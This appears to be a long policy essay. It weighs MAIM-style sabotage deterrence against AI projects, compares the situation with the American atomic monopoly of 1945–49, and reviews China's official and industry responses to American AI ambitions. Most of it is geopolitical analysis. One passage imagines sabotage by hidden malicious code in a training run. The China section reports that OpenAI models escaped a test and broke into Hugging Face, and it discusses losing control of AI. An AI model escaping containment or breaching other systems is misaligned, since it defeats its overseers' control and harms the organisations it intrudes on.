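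Perhaps deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has published exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its aircraft would never be shot down.

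These examples suggest that a vague threat can work, although rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. But a national blackout or a fighter jet in a country's airspace is hard to miss. With AI, the threat would be vague and the offence might also go unnoticed.

### Could outsiders see it?

Outsiders can see an AI project's buildings, its power supply and some of its chip purchases, but they have much more trouble finding out what its models can do. Jason Ross Arnold makes this his central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

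According to Abecassis, even the developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software flaws. They also often improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they did not foresee. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same prediction from outside, partly by interpreting what the developers believe. It might also be watching the wrong site, since Wildeford and Delaney expect that a country could hide a project underground or divide the work among ordinary-looking facilities.

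Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about espionage because the companies' security is so poor. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis fears it could take days or weeks. Over time they want inspections to supplement spying, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are.

Abecassis finds this reasoning circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it doesn't know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening assets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, though the target would have good reason to resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would accept inspections because the alternative is an all-out race with a high risk of escalation. That could happen, but the states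 would first have to get through a period of threats with poor information.

China could also have accurate information about an American project and still misjudge it. IAPS notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. They might know how many chips a company was using but not believe it was about to build superintelligence.

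Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published days after the original paper, feared the opposite mistake. They expected each side to examine the other's research with almost paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a government frightened of a rival's project would have poor evidence in any case. But if both sides have announced that they may sabotage each other, each also has to worry that the other is about to do it.

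Mazarr doubts there will be a decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its gains to take years to reach factories and armed forces. If he is right, the lack of a clear threshold is less alarming, because a state that misses one step has not lost everything. Mazarr admits that leaders might believe otherwise and act on that belief.

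### Would it stop the project?

Sabotage is much less certain to work than nuclear retaliation, which is credible partly because nobody can intercept enough of the missiles. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Abecassis compares attacks on hardware to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. An attack on AI chips would have to reach hardware that belongs to many organisations and differs in design, and an operator who notices the attack can switch off the power.

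Rehman and colleagues doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a smaller number of very large data centres. The disagreement is partly about what the attack has to achieve. Destroying the sites that can train the largest models would set the leader back, but crippling its whole AI industry would take many more strikes.

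In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development, though he warns that the sample is small.

IAPS gives one reason sabotage might accomplish more than its physical damage suggests. If China inserted hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might no longer trust its own models with military tasks. It would then have the world's most capable AI but be afraid to put it to the military use that worried China.

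But the prospect of a delay may not deter a state that expects to win everything. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a country that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. Such a state may therefore see little to lose by trying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values dominance at 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage would stop the project with probability *s*. Racing then has an expected value of 100(1 − *s*) − 10. If giving up is worth zero, the country races unless *s* is above 0.9.

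The saboteur could lower that figure by adding a punishment. If every stopped project also brought a loss of 100, racing would be worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10 − 100*s*, and any *s* above 0.45 would deter it. Or the saboteur could make restraint more attractive. Suppose there were no punishment, but a country that held back could keep developing safer AI alongside its rival, and this was worth 40. Any *s* above 0.5 would then deter racing.

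Abecassis fears that states would turn to punishment because sabotage alone is too weak, and that punishment is much more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a state can avoid sabotage without giving up AI. They also think MAIM could be useful against a rival that raced anyway. Having to spend heavily on protection would slow the rival down, and refusing inspections and ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. The threat would then make the bid slower and more visible, but other states would still have to decide how to respond.

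A project spread over many sites is hard to deter with threats of sabotage because a few attacks can't destroy enough of it. The attacker has to find and hit more targets and explain a larger operation to the world. If the developers can keep training the model at the surviving sites, the attack also delays the project less.

Progress through algorithms is harder still to stop by sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms, like better hardware designs, do not depend on a huge cluster of chips in one place. Researchers can look for more efficient training methods on smaller machines, so losing a large data centre would not necessarily stop them. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,000 in five years, and far more buildings could hold it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum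 therefore expect sabotage to slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently.

MAIM's defenders mostly accept this. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated, or threaten anyone who starts building a large underground data centre. Such an agreement would mainly bind countries willing to be vulnerable.

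Mazarr gives Washington the opposite advice. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he wants to make the American AI industry more resilient, but he also wants formal commitments not to attack the other side's AI. Neither country would need MAIM if both followed this advice and believed each other. But if they hardened their projects without that trust, each would lose its easiest way of stopping the other.

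### Would it stay limited?

MAIM's threat of sabotage is hard to believe unless a state can damage a rival's most valuable industry without starting a general war, whereas mutual assured destruction never depended on a nuclear war staying small. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

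A missile strike would be more dangerous. IAPS thinks that if China fired long-range missiles at the United States, American officers could not tell whether the approaching missiles carried nuclear warheads. AI infrastructure also supports the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant as limited arms control could look like the start of a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could get worse. A well-funded project might use many copies of its own AI to find and fix security flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked. The rival would then have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced model was training there.

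Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably prevent the attack. That gives the leader a reason to move faster and its rival another reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on gradual escalation to contain these dangers. A state would begin with minor interference and increase it in stages to show how seriously it took the matter, while talks continued. They also say that the threat of sabotage can deter a project even if no one knows who would carry it out, because the risk of losing the project is enough.

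Anonymous sabotage might discourage investment in a project, but it is a poor way to bargain. A government that doesn't know who attacked it can't negotiate with the attacker, and may retaliate against the wrong country.

States other than the United States and China could also threaten sabotage. IAPS thinks Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI, may therefore have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not settle either danger.

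### One analyst's odds

Delaney returned to the question for IAPS in December 2025 and put rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

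Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but it is the chance that the Chinese attacks happen and the United States then gives way. He defines the attacks as ones that cause such a delay, so on his numbers the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. His estimate also leaves out the best outcome for the theory, in which the United States anticipates the attacks and never races, although he mentions that possibility.

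His reasons are more useful than the totals. He thinks the United States might yield because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to slow its own AI too. But American hawks could portray any concession as surrender, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many empty "final warnings" before.

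### Facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts, such as how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence, how many sites an attacker would have to disable and how long that would delay the project, and whether inspectors could tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. Engineers and intelligence services could learn more about all three, but may not learn enough before governments have to choose.

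Rehman and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about who would be the aggressor. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. The answer depends on whether building a technology that could subjugate others already wrongs them, which more intelligence about data centres would not resolve.

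Whether MAIM is desirable also depends on which future one prefers. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM would preserve the current balance of power, and that the United States might have to give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic with AI. Delaney's later analysis compares a nuclear war, a slow, negotiated path to superintelligence shared with China, and an American victory in the race. People who agreed on the probability of each could still disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be compared with losing control of AI, or how much worse a shared future would be than an American one.

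These preferences lead to opposite advice about computer security. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of protection against foreign spies, so that rivals can watch their projects and, if necessary, disrupt them without missiles. Someone who wants the United States to win the race should want its data centres hardened in advance.

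## What happened when one state alone had the atomic bomb?

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This period is the closest precedent for the decisive lead in AI that some people expect one state to gain. The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb as fast as it could, and the United States didn't stop it, although some prominent Americans wanted to do so by force. One case can't prove a theory. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But the case shows how real governments weighed the things that the bargaining model treats as numbers.

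### How strong was the monopoly?

The American government kept the size of its arsenal secret. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) recounts that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main drafter of the country's atomic energy law, complained that almost nobody knew whether it had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy published official numbers in 1993, but *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher figures.

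| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

On either count, the United States had about a dozen bombs at most until 1947. In September 1945 the air force had asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of the bomb. At the time there was enough material for one or two. By the official figures, the stockpile didn't reach the air force's minimum until 1949.

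American planners doubted that even a larger arsenal would win a war quickly. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), they saw atomic bombing as a more powerful version of the bombing of Germany and Japan. Their first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, written in 1946, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India and allowed for an eventual invasion. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee did not expect the attacks to defeat the Soviet Union and thought they might make the population more willing to fight.

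The war plan approved that December was even more pessimistic. *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, by the historian David Holloway, describes how the Western allies expected to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. Soviet planners seem to have imagined much the same war. The Soviet Union could not hit American cities with atomic bombs, but its army could do terrible damage to America's allies, so even the side with the atomic monopoly would have suffered heavy losses in a war.

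### Did it give the United States its way?

President Truman expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin. That expectation was first tested in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London to discuss the peace. The Americans hoped the Soviet delegation would be more willing to compromise, but it was stubborn. Holloway attributes this to Stalin's fear that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". By December the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had concluded that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations and took up a proposal for international control instead.

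Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe after Stalin blockaded West Berlin. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following spring. The bombers may have made Stalin more careful, though nobody can separate their effect from the airlift's.

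Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. It also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe. This evidence suggests that the monopoly did more to discourage a Soviet attack than to make Stalin give up anything he already had, since the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during the four years the monopoly lasted.

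### The Soviet Union catches up

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentii Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a new committee overseeing work on a Soviet bomb, as Holloway recounts. A small research effort became a crash programme in a country that the war had devastated.

Stalin publicly belittled the atomic bomb while spending heavily to build one. He told the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. A month later his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the United Nations that if one side used atomic bombs, the other might respond with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else." Both men signaled to Washington that threats would not work, without revealing how far behind the Soviet project was.

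Spies helped the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the American project with the British team, passed on information. Partly to justify the cost, the Americans also published an official account of how they had made the bomb, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Soviet readers compared two editions and noticed that the second left out a remark about an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford, which alerted them to look out for it.

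The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than it had planned but several years earlier than the CIA thought probable. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come closer in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that no one could monopolise the raw materials. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, disagreed. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium and thought the Soviet Union had too little of its own. He wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry used axle grease where American industry used fine lubricating oils. Many officials were so sure of America's lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

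### The offer to give up the bomb

Both countries negotiated about abolishing atomic bombs while they worked on them. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power company, produced a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was the plan's main scientific author.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report held that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still have power stations and research reactors under licence. Any national plant that could contribute to a bomb would otherwise be illegal, so nobody would need to work out whether its purpose was innocent. The Authority would spread its plants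 among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge and bombs in stages, but the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. The plan also didn't mention punishments, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who was popular in Congress, to present the American position. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no great power could veto. It also left more of the mining to private companies. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, and the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system was working.

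Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium, then control | Ban and destruction of bombs |
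| American bombs | Last to go | Gone within three months |
| Enforcement | International, without a veto | National law; veto remains |

The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to give up its main asset first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue with the agreement. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know which Soviet sites to target.

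Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real remedy would be war, and no vote at the United Nations could prevent other countries from waging it.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan was effectively dead by early 1947.

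### Why the talks failed

Stalin would probably never have agreed to the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway concludes from Stalin's papers that he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a respectable alternative. The Soviet delegation even softened its position in November 1946, when Stalin approved Molotov's suggestion to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. Molotov had suggested it because the Americans were scoring points by saying the proposals included none. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

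The Americans were not much more flexible. They had sent most of their army home and thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says officials disagreed about the veto but never considered changing the rest of the offer. Historians disagree about whether Baruch was serious. Shane Maddock thinks he designed the plan as propaganda, while others attribute his changes to vanity, caution and a wish to protect private business.

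Better diplomacy would probably not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without frightening the Soviet government. Inspectors who could find a hidden bomb factory could also find targets for an air raid, and a government that kept so much from its own people had other reasons to keep foreigners out. The American monopoly made this commitment problem worse, because the Soviet Union would have been most exposed in the early stages, when only the Americans had bombs.

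The Commission dissolved in 1952. Governments later settled for less, creating the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and making agreements that slowed the spread of weapons without abolishing them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with superintelligence in mind, suggests that these partial measures may be more feasible than giving one authority a monopoly.

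### What the allies did

Most friendly governments supported the United States in public. Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had endorsed Baruch's proposals within five days of his speech. Privately they were less happy. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported in December 1946 that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained of American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

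The American monopoly attracted allies in Western Europe, whose governments wanted American protection and got a formal promise of it in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. But Britain, the strongest of these allies, was unwilling to depend entirely on the American bomb and wanted its own. British scientists had helped build the American one, and McMahon's law of 1946 cut their government off from the results. Britain restarted its own project and tested a bomb in October 1952.

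The British grew more worried in November 1950, during the Korean War, when Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur might decide for himself whether to use the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to make sure the decision would stay with the president.

### Calls for war before it was too late

Some people thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. They included generals such as Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, and the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum in his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes* under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

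The best-known British advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, until then famous as a pacifist. Scholars still argue over what he advocated. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, says that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. According to The Spectator (1996), when Russell was asked on the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he said, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it". Blitz thinks Russell misdescribed his earlier position.

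The two readings differ less than they seem to. A threat of war prevents war only if the other side gives in, and Stalin's record since 1945 suggested that he would not. Anyone making Russell's threat would have needed to decide in advance what to do if Stalin refused.

Similar ideas reached the president from inside the government. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an official board recommended that the United States redefine aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman the board's report with the relevant paragraphs bracketed so that he would notice them, and said the decision was political. Gentile treats the recommendation as an argument for preventive war, though part of it would also apply to a pre-emptive strike on bombers about to take off.

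Truman rejected preventive war. He later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", the administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him.

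NSC 68, the strategy review that officials gave Truman in April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. The review acknowledged that the case for such a war had some force, but judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and would leave it able to seize most of Europe and Asia. It also warned that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and that even more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt it was just. It recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces instead.

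During the monopoly, the public did not want another big war, and politicians were under pressure to bring soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe write that public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950. But in Britain, the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned Russell's statements by 28 votes to 8 in November 1950, at a meeting that 50 of its 422 members attended, according to Bone.

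### Why the United States didn't exploit it

Historians mostly agree on the reasons but not on which mattered most. Marc Trachtenberg, in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989), showed that many American officials, not just a few outspoken generals, feared the shifting balance. In his account the United States avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951 largely because it felt too weak for one and expected to be stronger after rearming. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the Pentagon's files, calls Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important explanation. Holloway stresses that political leaders, perhaps influenced by public opinion and the peace movement, came to see the bomb as fundamentally different from other weapons, while military planners still thought of it as one more weapon. Gentile shows how much the planners needed allies, both for air bases and as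 countries worth defending.

The timing helps a little in weighing these reasons. Weakness and overconfidence are nearly enough to explain what happened before August 1949, because the arsenal was small and a government that expects to keep its monopoly for many years sees no need to rush into a war to protect it. Matthews and Anderson made their speeches a year after the monopoly ended.

After that, weakness explains less of America's restraint. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs on the official count, far more than the Soviet Union, and still didn't attack. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration formally ruled out preventive war. Moral scruples probably mattered more by then, but so did the growing number of Soviet bombs that could reach America's allies. The later years therefore don't settle the argument between Trachtenberg and those who stress morality.

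The American atomic monopoly neither confirms nor refutes RAND's finding that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than its rival. The United States discussed attacking far more seriously than the Soviet Union could have, since the Soviet Union had no way to reach the American project. But the United States held back when war looked likely to bring heavy losses and the end of its monopoly looked distant.

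### How AI compares

Groves expected scarce uranium and backward industry to keep the Soviet Union behind, and American policy now relies in a similar way on advanced chips to keep rivals behind in AI. Chips may be a better bottleneck, because making them requires very specialised equipment, whereas uranium only has to be found and refined. But the people most confident in the American lead on the bomb knew the least about the Soviet programme.

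The American government owned the bomb, the factories and the secrets, whereas private companies own most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in 2021 that AI was also more open and international than the bomb had been, and already valuable to the economy. A government could promise to destroy its bombs without making its citizens poorer, but giving up advanced AI would make them poorer.

A monopoly on advanced AI may never be as clear as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb that began in 1945. For four years no other state had an atomic bomb of any kind, whereas one 2025 estimate put China about six months behind the United States in AI. But a lead in AI might become usable much faster, because a finished model can be copied very quickly, while making enough plutonium and uranium for a hundred bombs took years.

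The bomb's effects were also widely known after it destroyed two cities, and when the Soviet Union tested its own, American aircraft detected the fallout within days. There would be no comparable evidence to show a government that a rival had crossed an important threshold in AI, or to convince a doubtful public that the danger was real.

In the late 1940s the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, which partly made up for the Soviet Union's lack of a bomb. China today has nuclear weapons, which should protect it better than that army protected the Soviet Union, unless AI could find and disable those weapons.

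Additional atomic weapons also added little once a country could destroy its enemy's cities even after suffering a surprise attack, so the Soviet Union could become fairly secure without matching every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being strategically useful. If they are right, a country that reached the leader's present level would still have reason to fear the leader's next advance.

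## How has China responded to American claims to AI dominance?

Chinese leaders have responded to American claims to AI dominance mostly by trying to rely less on American technology, using AI throughout their economy, and calling for international rules. They have not announced a race to superintelligence, but governments don't always disclose such plans. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while he hurried to build one, so it makes sense to compare what Chinese officials say with what China buys, builds and agrees to.

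### Chip controls

In November 2024 the US-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Beijing does not seem to have given a prominent official answer, perhaps because this was only a recommendation. Two weeks later the US government extended the restrictions it had introduced in 2022 on selling China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers and arms manufacturers need.

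The American controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, the shortage of computing power forces them to choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions later. In a discussion among Chinese AI developers in Beijing in January, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu said China was strong in electricity and infrastructure but short of chip-making capacity, especially in lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. He was even more concerned about attitudes, saying that Chinese teams quickly reproduce a method once somebody has shown that it works, but too few people will bet on one that might fail.

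Official writers prefer to present US export controls as a push to innovate. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in the Communist Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, Yang (2026) admits that China still depends on others for the best training chips and that the main theoretical breakthroughs came from the West. But Yang expects outside pressure to free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and lead it to its own cheaper method. In August, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) claimed that China had already "blazed a new path" in chips.

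The Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, was less triumphant on 25 November. According to etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026), the newspaper complained that local governments had rushed to build data centres with cheaper chips that cannot keep up with larger models, while the big internet companies competed for advanced chips. China is therefore short of advanced chips and may have too many data centres that use weaker ones.

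China's orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy from the United States under licence, indicate its priorities better than these articles do. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, in which it was "probably many years behind". Passing up the H200 would be odd if Chinese leaders expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years. It makes more sense if they are preparing for a long competition and do not want a supplier that could cut them off. However, Bessent has an interest in making American policy look successful, and low orders could also reflect the price or the licence terms.

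### Does Beijing believe in a decisive lead?

Superintelligence has appeared more often in Chinese official writing in 2026, but mostly as a danger to humanity. There is much less sign that Chinese leaders expect it to bring American domination. A government could believe that superintelligence is possible without believing that whoever builds it will dominate everyone else, because it might expect the technology to spread quickly or escape its makers' control.

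Chinese policy has concentrated on deployment. RAND contrasts Washington's talk of a race to AGI with Beijing's more concrete discussion of economic and industrial uses. By 2030 the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Global Times measures progress by adoption, reporting that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers use AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI. "AI Plus", the government's main programme, is meant to bring AI into the rest of the economy.

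Yang gives a theoretical reason for this policy, which is that AI is a tool for raising productivity and not an independent mind. Yang argues that people who imagine machines replacing humanity could lead the country into a "strategic misjudgement". The Chinese advantages Yang lists are abundant electricity, a complete range of industries, many places to try AI out, plentiful data, and a state that can concentrate resources. These mainly help China use AI widely, though electricity and state backing would also help it train the largest models. Another scholar, Jiang Yuhao, doubts that even the economic payoff is arriving. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang argues that productivity gains remain concentrated among software developers and data centre operators, especially in America.

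However, a country can deploy AI and race at the same time. Selling AI to factories helps pay for chips and research, and RAND notes that Chinese leaders also want AI to improve their armed forces. The policy is better evidence of what they expect to gain in the next few years than of what they would do if they believed superintelligence was close.

Chinese companies sound more ambitious than the government. In June, SCMP's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers as trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an AI safety blogger's survey of Chinese statements, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in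 AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

If he is right, each side could badly misread the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as grounds for sabotage because they expect it to lead to superintelligence. A Chinese engineer who sees it as a sensible way to save labour might not realise that announcing it could alarm Washington.

### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, the article said AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

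Others in China had already raised similar ideas. In January the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. One of the speakers, Zeng Yi, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. At a forum there in July, he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Academics at Fudan University went further in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describing superintelligence as increasingly a real-world problem and criticising the habit of seeing AI only as a tool. Red Flag Manuscript published roughly the same view that month.

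Qiushi's website had also discussed the danger of losing control of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) reported that a growing number of people saw this as a real risk rather than science fiction, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong mainly blamed the American preference for letting the market lead, but also thought European regulation was too strict and insisted that the answer was not to stop developing or using AI.

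The November article therefore brought into the journal itself an idea that Party media already allowed people to discuss. Readers disagree about what this means, and part of the dispute is over translation. The article's term, 智能爆发, can mean an intelligence explosion in the technical sense, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The article did not use 智能爆炸, a more literal equivalent of "intelligence explosion".

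It is unclear whether Qiushi was announcing a policy or only publishing an opinion. The Party uses the journal to explain its doctrine, so its editors would not print a warning about human survival carelessly. But jacquesthibs notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. A People's Daily commentary published less than two weeks before the Qiushi article, *人民锐评：“乌镇时间”，为人工智能立心* (Zhang, 2026), was calmer. It said that AI's "singularity" had not yet arrived and that humans would keep the initiative until it did.

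Xi Jinping's language hardly changed either. Three days after the article appeared, he told Trump that AI should always remain under human control, as he had said in Washington in September. The article probably means that officials are now allowed to take the danger seriously in public, not that anyone has told them to act on it. A speech by Xi repeating the warning, or a Chinese rule limiting automated AI research, would be stronger evidence of a policy.

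Even if it were policy, the warning is about people losing control of machines, and not about one country dominating another.

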